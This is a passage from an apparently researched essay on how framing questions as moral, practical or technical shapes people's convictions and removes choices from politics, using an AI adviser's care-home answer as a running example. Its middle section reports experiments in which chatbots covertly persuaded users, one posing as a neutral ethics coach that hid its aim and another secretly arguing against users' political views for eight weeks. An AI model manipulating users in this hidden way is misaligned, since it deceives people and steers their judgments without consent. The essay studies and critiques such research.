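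In the second study, 239 American meat-eaters completed three sessions of videos about animal suffering and four questionnaires over about a month. This time 57 people came to moralize eating meat more, 46 stayed about the same and 136 moralized it slightly less. The third study repeated the procedure with 350 frequent meat-eaters who had said at the start that eating meat was not at all immoral. Again, decreases in moralization outnumbered increases.

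Counting how many people moralized makes the course look less effective than it was. In the second study, moralization scores rose by about 0.4 points per questionnaire on a five-point scale among those who moralized, and fell by about 0.05 among those who went down. The average therefore rose a little even though most people's scores fell. Those who moralized were also more willing to become vegetarian, at 2.7 out of 5 compared with 1.3 among those whose scores fell.

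The best predictors of moralization in all three studies were piggybacking and emotions such as guilt and disgust about eating meat. In the third study, beliefs about animal suffering stopped predicting moralization once the researchers took these two predictors into account, which suggests that such beliefs affect moralization through them. People who found meat tastier moralized less.

These studies have no control group. Some people's moralization scores would have risen or fallen over a month without any videos, and sorting people afterwards by how they changed makes that drift look like a response to the videos. The declines are small enough that they could be noise, though Feinberg and colleagues interpret them as reactance. To measure piggybacking, they asked people how far the topic made them think about their moral values, which is close to asking whether they had moralized it.

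### Evidence against harm as the cause

Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt (2018) argue in *Attitude Moralization* that the process by which a preference becomes a moral conviction is probably neither intuitive nor rooted in perceived harm. They base this on two laboratory experiments and an election survey.

In the first experiment, people took what they thought was a test of quick recognition. Pictures flashed on a screen for either 14 milliseconds, too short to see consciously, or 250 milliseconds. Depending on the group, the pictures included aborted fetuses, abused animals, overflowing toilets or ordinary furniture. In a supposedly unrelated survey afterwards, only people who had consciously seen the fetuses reported more moral conviction about abortion than those who had seen furniture, but they didn't rate the issue as more important. A second experiment replicated the effect. Disgust accounted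 for it statistically, while perceived harm and anger did not.

Americans answered the survey twice during the 2012 presidential campaign. Enthusiasm for their own candidate and hostility to the other predicted growing moral conviction about each, but the harm or good they expected from either candidate's victory did not.

So general disgust doesn't seem to be enough, and the emotion seems to have to concern the issue itself. But later work weakens the case against perceived harm as a cause of moralization. In 2020, Wisneski and colleagues published a larger, preregistered experiment, with the analysis fixed in advance. They tried to induce disgust or anger, succeeded only with anger, and found no effect on conviction. When they explored how people had changed over time, perceived harm predicted moralization and none of the emotions did, the reverse of the earlier result. This analysis was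 not preregistered, so it is only suggestive.

The 2018 studies may also have tested the wrong kind of harm. Participants rated harms, but Schein and Gray use "harm" to mean something people feel. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, a later paper from Gray's group, tries to reconcile the two sides by treating harm as an intuitive perception and distinguishing gut feelings from emotional reactions to a particular thing. If people feel harm and disgust at the same moment, it will be hard to tell from a questionnaire which one led to the moral conviction.

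The choice of issue matters too. *The what, how, and why of moralization* (Rhee, Schein and Bastian, 2019) distinguishes moral recognition, in which someone first sees a neutral matter as moral, from later increases in its moral weight, which Skitka and colleagues call amplification. Most Americans already see abortion as at least partly a moral issue, so a photograph can amplify their existing view. Few see meat that way. Skitka and colleagues now suggest that recognition takes more thought and more attention to harm, while a shock may be enough for amplification. This explanation fits the results, but it was devised to account for them, and nobody has yet tested it on both kinds of issue in one study. An adviser's choice of category would mostly affect recognition, because the daughter who asks only about care-home fees may not have seen her question as moral.

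### What goes with moral conviction

People with a moral conviction are more politically active. Skitka and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 40 issues and about 39,000 cases in which conviction predicted voting and activism equally well on the left and the right. A sense of obligation seems to explain much of this link. In three studies of university disputes, obligation accounted for the link between conviction and planned activism, while the belief that activism would work did not.

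People who hold a view as a moral conviction also defer less to authority. In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld the right of states to allow physician-assisted suicide. People's moral conviction about assisted suicide was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling as fair than their earlier opinion of the Court was. People with moral convictions also tend to keep their view when most of a group disagrees, even if they have to state it publicly.

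The other correlates are less attractive. Studies in the United States and China have found that people with strong moral convictions prefer to keep their distance from opponents, and in experiments they sit farther away. They think less of politicians who compromise, and they bargain harder in games that represent political disputes. They are also more likely to see their view as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as valid everywhere (0.44). Their views also last longer, according to Luttrell and Togans (2021), although this varies by topic.

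Almost all of this evidence is correlational. Someone who grew up in a family of activists might have both strong convictions and a habit of protesting, without one causing the other. Controlling for attitude strength rules out only one alternative explanation. The 2012 election survey also found influence in both directions. People with more conviction about a candidate early in the campaign later felt more strongly and saw more harm or benefit in that candidate winning.

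Some of the studies are experiments, but most of these vary something other than conviction. Mullen and Nadler (2008) had people read about a legal decision and lent them a pen to fill out a questionnaire. People were more likely to steal the pen if the decision went against their moral convictions than if it agreed with them. This shows that an offensive ruling can make people less law-abiding, but not that turning a preference into a conviction would do the same.

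An experiment by Van Bavel and colleagues (2012) comes closer to what an adviser does. People were quicker to judge whether everyone should do something if they had first judged whether it was right or wrong than if they had first judged whether it was practical or pleasant. The difference came from the question they answered, not from convictions they already had. But a difference in speed is a small effect, and experiments with persuasive messages test the idea more directly.

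If the correlations are causal, treating a question as moral has drawbacks as well as benefits. An adviser who persuades the daughter that her brother has a duty to help might get him to fly in, but might also make it harder for the two of them to agree on anything once he arrives.

### Amoralization and the circumcision study

Rozin and colleagues gave divorce and marijuana as American examples of amoralization, which psychologists have studied much less than moralization. *Tweaking the Moral Temperature* tests both processes using male and female circumcision. Americans generally treat male circumcision as a matter of custom or preference and female circumcision as a moral issue.

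The researchers ran two studies with convenience samples of 757 and 637 American adults. Participants who read facts about the harm of male circumcision and its negative effects on sexual functioning tended to feel more negative emotion, see more harm and see a greater violation of autonomy. These responses predicted stronger moral opposition. Participants who read facts about a lack of harm from female circumcision tended to feel weaker emotion, see less harm and express weaker moral opposition.

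Amoralization may therefore work through the same channels as moralization, in reverse. The study also supports a role for perceived harm, which the 2018 paper called into question, but emotion and perceived harm moved together, so the study can't separate their effects. The pathways are statistical, since the researchers varied the messages but only measured the feelings and beliefs in between.

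The messages changed how participants categorized the issue by giving them facts, without telling them whether it was a moral one. An adviser could do the same by choosing which facts to mention, even if every fact is true.

This example also shows why amoralization can be dangerous. "Female circumcision" covers practices that differ greatly in severity, and a reassuring message about one could make people care less about another that badly injures girls. Specialists disagree about how to discuss the subject. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Circumcision* page describes a 2025 essay in the Journal of Medical Ethics on the unintended harms of the global campaign against female genital cutting. A conviction scale can't establish whether a weaker conviction is an improvement here, because that depends on the facts about each practice and on what a child is owed.

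### When moralization is insight and when it is error

Rozin and colleagues also list slavery as an example of moralization in American history. This moralization was a gain in moral insight, because those who changed their minds recognized the terrible harm slavery had always done as a reason to condemn it. Enslaved people knew of that harm long before most free Americans called slavery wrong.

Attitudes to fatty food are an example of the opposite. Rozin and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Stein and Nemeroff, in which American college students read descriptions of other students and rated those who ate mostly high-fat food as less nice and less considerate than those who ate mostly fruit and vegetables. The students had turned a fact about health into a judgment of character, though diet is almost no guide to how people treat their friends. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik use the word "mismoralization"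 in the title of a 2022 paper on public health, which Zhang (2026) cites in *Moralization*.

The two cases differ in whether the moral judgment responds to something real about how people treat one another. That test works for clear cases, but it focuses mainly on harm and rights, and many of the poorer Brazilians Haidt interviewed would find it too narrow. The strength of a conviction doesn't show whether it is right. A slaveholder who sincerely believed slavery was right could have answered 5 to all of Skitka's questions, just as an abolitionist could. Both would probably have resisted pressure to change their minds, which helped the abolitionist withstand a hostile majority but also made the slaveholder less likely to correct his error.

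## Messages that moralize or amoralize an attitude, and how long the change lasts

People with strong moral convictions compromise less and keep their views for longer, but we can't tell from this what happens when an adviser calls a question moral. To find out, researchers have to give similar people different messages and compare their responses, as several have done. Most measured whether people changed their verdict, and only a few also measured whether people came to see the question as more or less of a moral issue.

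### Two kinds of reason for the same verdict

*Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiments closest to the care-home example. These were three online studies of American adults, one on crime-surveillance technology and two on hiring algorithms. Every persuasive message opposed the technology, but some gave moral reasons and others practical ones.

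All participants read a neutral description of the technology and who uses it. The control group read only this, while the others also read about the technology's disadvantages, with a factual example. In the surveillance study, one moral message was about harm and used words such as "misuse" and "damage", and another was about liberty and used words such as "intrusive". The nonmoral message was about expense and inefficiency and used words such as "costly" and "unfeasible". For the hiring algorithms, the moral message was about harm and bias. The researchers illustrate this kind of argument with the claim that new technologies "can cause harm and be used to discriminate against people".

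Participants then rated their support for the technology and their moral conviction about it. In the first two studies they had answered the same questions a week earlier, so the researchers could measure change. The table shows each group's difference from the control group in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

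| Study | Message | Increase in opposition | Change in moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crime surveillance (2,151 people) | Harm | 0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Liberty | 0.42 | +0.16 |
| | Cost | 0.43 | −0.10 (could be chance) |
| 2. Hiring algorithms (1,590 people) | Harm and fairness | 0.44 | +0.22 |
| | Cost | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3. Hiring algorithms (1,015 people) | Harm and fairness | 0.78 | +0.55 |
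| | Cost | 0.67 | −0.20 |

The moral and cost messages were about equally persuasive, but they moved moral conviction in opposite directions. People can therefore reach the same verdict and still differ in how far they see the issue as a moral one. In the third study, the average reader of the cost message had a weaker moral conviction than about 58% of the control group, and the average reader of the moral message had a stronger one than about 71%. The gap in moral conviction between the two kinds of message ranged from 0.26 to 0.75 standard deviations. This gap is more relevant than the one between either message and no argument, because an adviser has to answer in one category or another.

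In the third study, the cost message also made people more certain of their views and their views more extreme, even as their moral conviction fell. The message is therefore unlikely to have just weakened their attitudes. The moral message is harder to interpret because it raised every measure of attitude strength, including importance and certainty, so the rise in conviction may be partly a general strengthening. The amoralizing effect is smaller, but it is clearer evidence that a message can specifically change whether people see an attitude as moral.

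Readers of the moral message reported more anger and disgust than the control group. Readers of the cost message thought more about how expensive the algorithm was, and people who thought more about expense tended to have less moral conviction. The researchers measured these thoughts and feelings but didn't manipulate them, so these may not have caused the changes in conviction. But attention to cost is a plausible explanation, and it fits the example of the daughter who starts adding up fees because her adviser did.

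The third study also tested willingness to compromise. Participants played a game for money, supposedly with someone who held the opposite view, and reached a deal only if both players chose the same one of six policies. People who had read the moral message conceded slightly less than the control group (0.16 standard deviations) and were more likely to support a mayoral candidate who refused to negotiate. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the cost message did not make people more willing to compromise than the control group. Amoralizing an issue may therefore reduce conflict less than its advocates hope.

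These studies don't show how deep the changes go. The moral message about hiring used the word "immoral", and a few moments later the researchers asked whether people's positions were connected to their moral beliefs. Some participants may have repeated what they had just read. A later measurement would help distinguish a changed conviction from a fresh memory of the message, but the researchers took none. The first two studies did include a week's gap, but it came before participants read the message.

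Participants also began with an average moral conviction between 4.65 and 5 on a seven-point scale, so the messages strengthened or weakened an existing moral view, and moral recognition was not tested.

Message length may matter too. Kodapanakkal and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Van Zant and Moore that found no difference in moralization among moral, pragmatic and ambiguous messages. They suspect the messages were too brief. If so, an adviser that mentions duty in a single sentence might have no measurable effect.

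### Moral labels and lasting attitudes

An adviser can also call an attitude moral without giving any reasons. In a similar test in 2016, Andrew Luttrell and colleagues led people to believe that an attitude they already held was based on moral concerns. The attitude became harder to change, although people did not necessarily become more certain of it or think it more important. An adviser who tells someone "this is a moral issue for you" may have the same effect. But the participants already had an opinion. If someone is undecided, the label might instead prompt her to think.

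A later experiment by Luttrell's group suggests that the effect of an argument depends on how a person already sees the issue. Practical arguments persuaded only people whose attitudes were not moral. People with moral convictions were no more resistant than others to moral arguments, such as the claim that recycling can be "harmful and immoral". On this evidence, an answer about fees would have little effect on a daughter who already sees the move as a matter of duty. In the surveillance and hiring studies, however, participants had fairly strong moral convictions on average, and the cost message persuaded them as much as the moral messages did. The topic may explain the difference, because people have had decades to form a view on recycling and much less time to form one on hiring algorithms.

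If an adviser moralizes an attitude, the attitude might last longer. Luttrell and Togans followed people's views on 19 topics over periods of two days to two months. In their first study, 454 American students gave their opinion of alcohol twice, about two months apart. Among students who saw their view as more of a moral one, a one-point difference in the first answer predicted a difference of 0.83 points in the second. Among those who saw it as less of one, it predicted a difference of only 0.67. When Luttrell and Togans controlled for certainty, importance and similar measures, moral conviction still clearly predicted stability in four of the five studies, but not in the alcohol study.

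These students had moralized their opinions before the study, perhaps because they came from religious families or had seen a relative drink too much. A conviction that someone forms after reading a paragraph in a laboratory may fade much faster. The second survey also asked only what students thought of alcohol, so it shows that their opinions lasted but not that they still saw them as moral.

Moral messages do not always have the effects that researchers expect. In *Green and Good?* (2024), 715 American adults read either a control message or one of five moral messages about climate change, which appealed to care, fairness, group loyalty, authority or purity. The researchers predicted that each moral message would work best on people who held the value it appealed to. As a side effect, they expected a well-matched message to make readers feel more outrage at people who don't care about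 the environment and want less to do with them.

Contrary to both predictions, matching the message to the reader's values did not increase support for climate policies or make the message seem more effective, although a mismatch made it seem less effective. Matching also did not increase outrage or the wish to keep a distance, though political ideology affected how the messages influenced people's willingness to interact with their opponents.

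This is weaker evidence against moralization than it may seem. The researchers measured moral conviction about the environment before people read the message, so they can't tell whether the message changed it. Only 109 to 132 people read each message, so the study could easily have missed an effect like the 0.16 found in the compromise game. Climate change is also so familiar, and so politically divisive in the United States, that one more moral message may have little effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every moral appeal makes people hostile.

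### A chatbot that changed ratings of wrongdoing

No published study seems to have adapted the cost-and-harm experiments to chatbots by having assistants give the same verdict in different categories and then measuring people's moral conviction. The chatbot experiments described here measured people's verdicts, how sure people were of them, or how wrong people thought an act was, but not which category people put the issue in.

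The last of these comes closest. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 ("not immoral at all") to 9 ("extremely immoral"). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, and a man loudly telling his wife that her dinner tastes awful. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

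For four of the acts, the chatbot was instructed to try to change the participant's rating while posing as a neutral ethics coach and never revealing its aim. If the participant had rated an act above 5, it brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person or the chance to put things right. If the rating was below 5, it brought up foreseeable harm and neglected duties. For the other four acts, a different chatbot discussed neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

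Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98, and were at 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings that it tried to raise rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, but these came from only 26 people. Ratings in the cats-and-dogs condition did not change reliably, with averages of 5.58, 5.55 and 5.38.

The design invites doubt because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own. Suppose a student would usually give the manager a 6, but today she gives him an 8 because a friend has just lost a promotion to the boss's nephew. If asked again in two weeks, she will probably give a rating closer to 6, whatever she has discussed in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The average for the cats-and-dogs condition can't show it, because the high ratings in that condition drift down, the low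 ones drift up, and the changes cancel out.

Teng and colleagues address this in their supplement. They split the cats-and-dogs ratings into high and low ones and compare each group with the ratings the chatbot had tried to move in the same direction. Over the five-minute conversation, the targeted ratings changed reliably, while the matched control ratings did not. The difference was fairly clear for low ratings (p = 0.008) but only just significant for high ones (p = 0.045). So the chatbot probably did change people's answers at the time.

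Their evidence that the change lasted is much weaker. Over the next two weeks, the control group's high ratings also fell, which the researchers attribute to regression, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it means that the gap between the groups was closing. If both groups started at 7.5, the chatbot could bring one down to 7.0 at once, and ordinary drift could bring the other down to 7.0 over two weeks. The results would show the same pattern, but nothing would be left of the chatbot's effect. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare the first ratings with the two-week ratings in the matched groups, and their supplement doesn't report that comparison.

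The abstract also describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but ratings taken right after the conversation and two weeks later did not differ reliably.

Using cats and dogs as the comparison topic causes another problem. People who spend five minutes discussing an act may change their minds about it even if nobody is trying to persuade them. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, a chatbot that took no side still shifted people's opinions compared with a control group. A better comparison for the Hong Kong study would be a chatbot that discussed the manager without trying to change people's views in either direction.

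Even if the shift is real, it is unclear whether people changed their verdict on the act or the category they put it in. Someone who lowers her rating of the rude husband from 7 to 5 may think he did something less wrong than she first believed, or she may have decided that shouting about dinner is bad manners and not a moral matter. The rating is the same in either case. Turiel's questions about authority and other countries, or a question about moral conviction, would have helped to distinguish the two.

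### Advice with and without reasons

People may follow moral advice even when it comes without an argument. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing five people. Participants first read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five, taken from real ChatGPT answers of December 2022. Some saw the full answer with its reasons, and others saw only the recommendation. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

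| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push: share who called it right | Advised not to push: share who called it right |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no reasons | 78% | 19% |

The recommendation made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, while the reasons made no detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a dilemma is unpleasant to think about, so people welcome any advice that resolves it and justify the advice afterwards. People who followed ChatGPT rated its moral authority lower than people who followed the moral advisor rated that advisor's, yet they found the advice more plausible, although the wording was the same.

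The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. The researchers kept only the 1,269 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, which leaves out those who paid little attention. The dilemma is also far from most people's experience. Few participants will have had a settled view to defend, and they knew much less about the stranger on the bridge than a daughter knows about her own mother.

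This experiment changed only the verdict. The researchers asked every participant what was right, and all the advice answered that question, so nobody had a chance to see the matter as anything but moral. An adviser's reasons may still have an influence. In the surveillance and hiring studies, moral and practical reasons also had much the same effect on the verdict, and the difference appeared only in answers to questions about moral conviction, which Krügel and colleagues did not ask. People who read a bare recommendation may come away with a different idea of what was at stake than people who read an argument about the value of each life.

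### How much of the change survives

Most of these experiments involve one short conversation or message, but many people use an assistant for months. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

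Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or about 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they require people to have a persuasive conversation, which a real chatbot can't do. The covert effect may have been small partly because few people often talk to a chatbot about economic policy.

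Large immediate effects can also shrink sharply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with an AI system initially moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, but 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, neither the AI system nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

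Doubt may last longer than a new opinion. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment that used a chatbot to try to either strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The chatbot made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident. Confidence in a view is also different from how someone categorizes the issue, since a person can be unsure whether abortion is wrong and still be certain that it is a moral question.

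All of these figures measure how long a verdict or a person's confidence in it lasts, and a change of category could fade faster or slower. An adviser who answers the care-home question in terms of fees resembles the covert chatbot in one respect, because the daughter doesn't know that the answer may be changing how she sees her choice. But the answer concerns what she asked about, so she doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. It also doesn't contradict anything she believes, so she has less reason to resist it.

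For some decisions, it hardly matters whether the effect lasts. If the daughter reads about fees in the evening and signs a contract with the home the next morning, she chooses while the answer about money is fresh in her mind. Two weeks later she may think again about what she owes her mother, but by then someone else may be living in the flat.

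## How questions are removed from political choice

All five answers to the care-home question left out how much home care the public should pay for. Political scientists who study depoliticization have asked who takes such choices away from voters and how.

### Three methods and four places

The political scientist Peter Burnham gave the best-known definition of depoliticization in 2001, as governments "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". He was writing about British ministers who wanted to carry out unpopular economic policies without taking the blame. Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller later distinguished three methods governments can use. A government can hand a decision to an expert body, as most capitalist states did in the 1990s when they gave central banks control of interest rates. It can bind itself with a rule, such as the British Labour government's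 "golden rule" that, over the economic cycle, it would borrow only to invest. Or it can persuade people that there is no choice to make, as centrist governments of the time did when they argued that global financial markets left them no other policy.

Politicians keep some control over the decisions they depoliticise. Wamsley (2024), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, notes that British governments frequently break or adjust the fiscal rules they impose on themselves. Flinders and Buller call depoliticisation "arena shifting" because the decision remains political after politicians move it somewhere voters find harder to influence.

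Colin Hay (2007) mapped the places an issue can move between. He defines politics as the realm of "contingency and deliberation", meaning matters that could turn out differently and that people can reason about together. The care of old people could be in any of his four places:

| Place | How people treat the care of old people |
|---|---|
| Government | Parliament debates whether to pay for home care |
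| Public debate | Campaigners and journalists argue about it, but no minister has to decide |
| Private life | Each family works it out alone |
| Necessity | The population is ageing and nobody can do anything about it |

Moving an issue up the table politicizes it, and moving it down depoliticizes it. The issue of smacking children moved up when legislatures took an interest in what had been a family matter. Environmental damage moves down when a government asks people to shop more carefully instead of regulating factories.

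Journalists and ordinary people, as well as ministers, can remove an issue from political choice. Wood points out in *Rethinking Depoliticisation* that journalists do it by dropping a subject, and that ordinary people do it in everyday conversation when they talk about austerity as inevitable. The choice can disappear even while people discuss the issue, as when everyone argues about immigration but the only policy anyone mentions is to limit it as far as possible. Governments have kept IVF treatment at arm's length while the public went on arguing about it in moral terms, so handing a decision to experts does not by itself stop people deliberating about it. Persuading them that there is nothing to decide is more likely to stop them, and an adviser, who has no power to set up an agency or pass a law, can do that too.

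*Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* objects that Hay's scheme tracks how issues become more or less politicized without explaining why. It attributes these shifts to the liberal idea that markets have natural laws, which governments should consult experts about and otherwise leave alone. The objection is fair, but the table is still useful for describing how an answer politicizes or depoliticizes a question.

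### Political problems in technical form

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) made an older and broader criticism in his 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'". He distinguished technical questions, about how to reach a goal, from practical ones, about how people want to live together. He applied this distinction to Western states after the Second World War, which had taken on preventing recessions and keeping the economy growing. Politicians presented this as a series of technical problems, and elections became a choice between teams of managers. Whether people wanted that kind of economy was no longer discussed. The Swedish sociologist Ulf Himmelstrand had already complained in 1962 of "a dull, technical discussion about means for promoting goals questioned by none".

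Habermas thought that treating political questions as technical ones was harder to resist than older ideologies. People could deny a king's claim to rule by divine right, but a minister who says that a policy works does not appear to have made any claim about justice for them to deny.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg turned the criticism back on Habermas. *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory* (Oraldi, 2023) explains his objection that Habermas treats technology as the same thing as technical reasoning, and so implicitly depoliticizes technology itself. Engineers could have built many machines differently, and different people would have benefited. Oraldi thinks Habermas can accept this if he separates technology from technical reasoning.

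The anthropologist James Ferguson studied a much smaller case in *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990). From 1975 to 1984, the World Bank, Canada's aid agency and the government of Lesotho ran a development project in the mountain district of Thaba-Tseka. Only 5% of the land was fit for crops, according to Ludewig's *Reading Notes*, so the project concentrated on livestock and grazing. Many of the men worked in South African mines and bought cattle with their wages as savings for old age. They had little interest in selling their animals to improve the pasture, but the planners described Lesotho as a country of isolated farmers who needed roads, markets and better methods.

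An accurate account of poverty in Lesotho would have included apartheid South Africa's control over migrant labour and the conduct of Lesotho's own government. An aid agency could fence pasture but couldn't change either of these. The livestock scheme failed, but the project left behind a road and government offices, including a police station. In the passage that Cochrane quotes, Ferguson concluded that such projects extend the state's power while "depoliticizing everything [they touch]", though he didn't think anyone had planned this.

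In *The Will to Improve* (2007), Tania Murray Li calls the same process "rendering technical". Experts mark out a problem, collect information about it, and describe it to match the remedies they can offer. Li worked in the highlands of Sulawesi, in Indonesia, where many farmers around a national park had too little land. Officials had drawn the park's boundaries across land that people wanted to farm, and other land had changed hands as cocoa farming spread. Conservation projects offered the farmers training and new sources of income, on the assumption that they lacked skill. In 2001 landless families occupied part of the park.

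The occupation shows that the technical description hadn't convinced the people it described, who knew they had no land. Two regional studies can't establish how often projects go this way, but they show how the available remedies can influence which causes get mentioned, and this could happen with any adviser. An assistant can draw up a budget for the daughter or suggest ways to sleep better, but it can't change the care system.

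### What a discount rate decides

Sometimes the political choice lies in which number to use. Economists use a discount rate to compare costs and benefits that fall in different years. At a yearly rate r, a loss of L in t years has a present value of L / (1 + r)^t. Suppose a policy would prevent $1 trillion of climate damage, in today's prices, a hundred years from now. At 1.4% a year, the damage is worth $1 trillion / 1.014^100 today, or about $249 billion. At 5% it is worth about $7.6 billion. If someone asks an adviser whether spending $50 billion on prevention now makes sense, the answer is yes at the lower rate and no at the higher one, though both answers look like arithmetic.

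A formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey shows where the rate comes from:

r = δ + η × g

Here g is the expected growth in consumption per person. The term η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ (delta) is the yearly reduction in how much people's wellbeing counts merely because they live later. The first row below gives the values used in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government, and the other rows vary them for illustration.

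| δ | η | g | Discount rate | Present value of $1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.0% | 2.1% | $125 billion |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $70 billion |
| 1.1% | 3 | 1.3% | 5.0% | $7.6 billion |

Growth is a matter of fact, though it is hard to forecast, and a more optimistic forecast alone halves the result, as the second row shows. But the first and last rows use the same forecast, so the whole difference between $249 billion and $7.6 billion comes from δ and η.

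The only component of δ that can be estimated empirically is the chance that humanity dies out and nobody is left to benefit, which Stern puts at 0.1% a year. The further 1% in the last row is a judgment that later people count for less. At 1.1% a year, the wellbeing of someone alive in a century counts for a third as much as that of someone alive now. The value of η is partly an empirical matter, since psychologists can study how much an extra dollar improves a rich person's life, but how far to favour the poor over the rich is a moral question.

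Economists who prefer a higher rate, such as William Nordhaus, instead base it on what investments earn. If money grows at 5% above inflation, $7.6 billion invested today becomes $1 trillion in a hundred years, and our descendants would rather inherit the proceeds of a $50 billion fund than the prevention that money could have bought. This argument is serious, but it assumes that the fund keeps earning 5% for a century and that someone eventually pays the money to the people who suffer the damage. No one has set up such a fund. Although the return on capital is a fact, using it to measure what we owe people who aren't born yet is a decision, and an adviser who reports only the $7.6 billion has made that decision for the user.

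### When moral condemnation closes the debate

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues in *On the Political* (2005) that moral language can remove questions from political choice, as technocracy does. She thinks democracy needs adversaries, people who fight each other over policy but accept each other's right to fight. If the main parties agree on nearly everything, voters who disagree turn to populists. The parties then call the populists evil, and so refuse to negotiate with them or consider what their supporters want.

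One of Mouffe's cases is Austria, where the two largest parties governed together for years and divided public posts between them. Jörg Haider's Freedom Party grew by attacking this arrangement. When it entered government in 2000, the other fourteen members of the European Union reduced diplomatic contacts with Austria. In her view, the outrage let the older parties avoid asking why so many Austrians had voted for Haider.

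An issue can be thoroughly moralized and still closed to political choice. The evidence on moral conviction partly supports Mouffe, since people with strong moral convictions do think less of politicians who compromise. But Haider had praised the employment policies of the Third Reich, and it was accurate to call that wrong. Mouffe herself would exclude people who reject liberty and equality for all. She wants to do so on political rather than moral grounds, but it's hard to see that principle as anything other than moral. Her warning applies best to condemning people. An adviser who mentions that a question has a moral side isn't condemning anyone and probably leaves more to discuss.

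### When delegation is legitimate

Some decisions go better when politicians hand them over. Wamsley sets out the economists' case for independent central banks, though he is sceptical of it. Suppose a government promises low inflation, and unions accept modest pay rises because they believe it. Before an election, the government can cut interest rates, which creates jobs for a while but pushes prices up. Unions learn to expect this and demand more pay from the start. The country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in jobs, which leaves everyone worse off than if the government had kept its promise. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and argue that a central banker who never faces an election can avoid it by making a promise that people believe.

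The argument for letting experts approve medicines is that few voters could assess the trials that show whether a pill prevents strokes and how often it damages the liver. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was too weak, sparing many American families the severe birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere. About a century ago, the journalist Walter Lippmann applied this argument to government in general. According to the news site Hvylya, he thought the modern world too vast for anyone to understand first-hand, and wanted "intelligence bureaus" to assemble the facts for citizens and officials. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) asks whether language models could now outperform humans as expert advisers to democratic assemblies, and sees promise in making expertise easier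 to get, but also new difficulties.

Setting interest rates and approving drugs are not purely technical decisions. Higher interest rates put some people out of work, and a drug regulator has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for relief. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggests that legislatures should delegate only where they can state a clear goal that the public broadly accepts. He would have them keep the big choices about values and about who gains and loses.

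This suggests that delegation is legitimate if people who answer to the public chose the goal, the remaining work is mostly about facts and methods, and the public can see the remaining value judgments and take the decision back. A parliament that debated how much future people count, fixed δ and η, and left the growth forecast to economists would meet these conditions. An economist who used a 5% discount rate because it was the software's default would not, even if parliament would have picked the same number.

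The care-home adviser does well on one part of the test because the daughter can ignore its answer about fees, while a borrower can't ignore an interest rate. It does badly on another part because she never asked it to decide what kind of question she had, and she can't easily see that it did.

### Whether chatbots are a technocratising force

The philosopher Dan Williams argues that chatbots are already changing who influences public opinion. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (3 March 2026). In passages quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Williams says that social media moved influence from experts to popular beliefs and biases, and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion".

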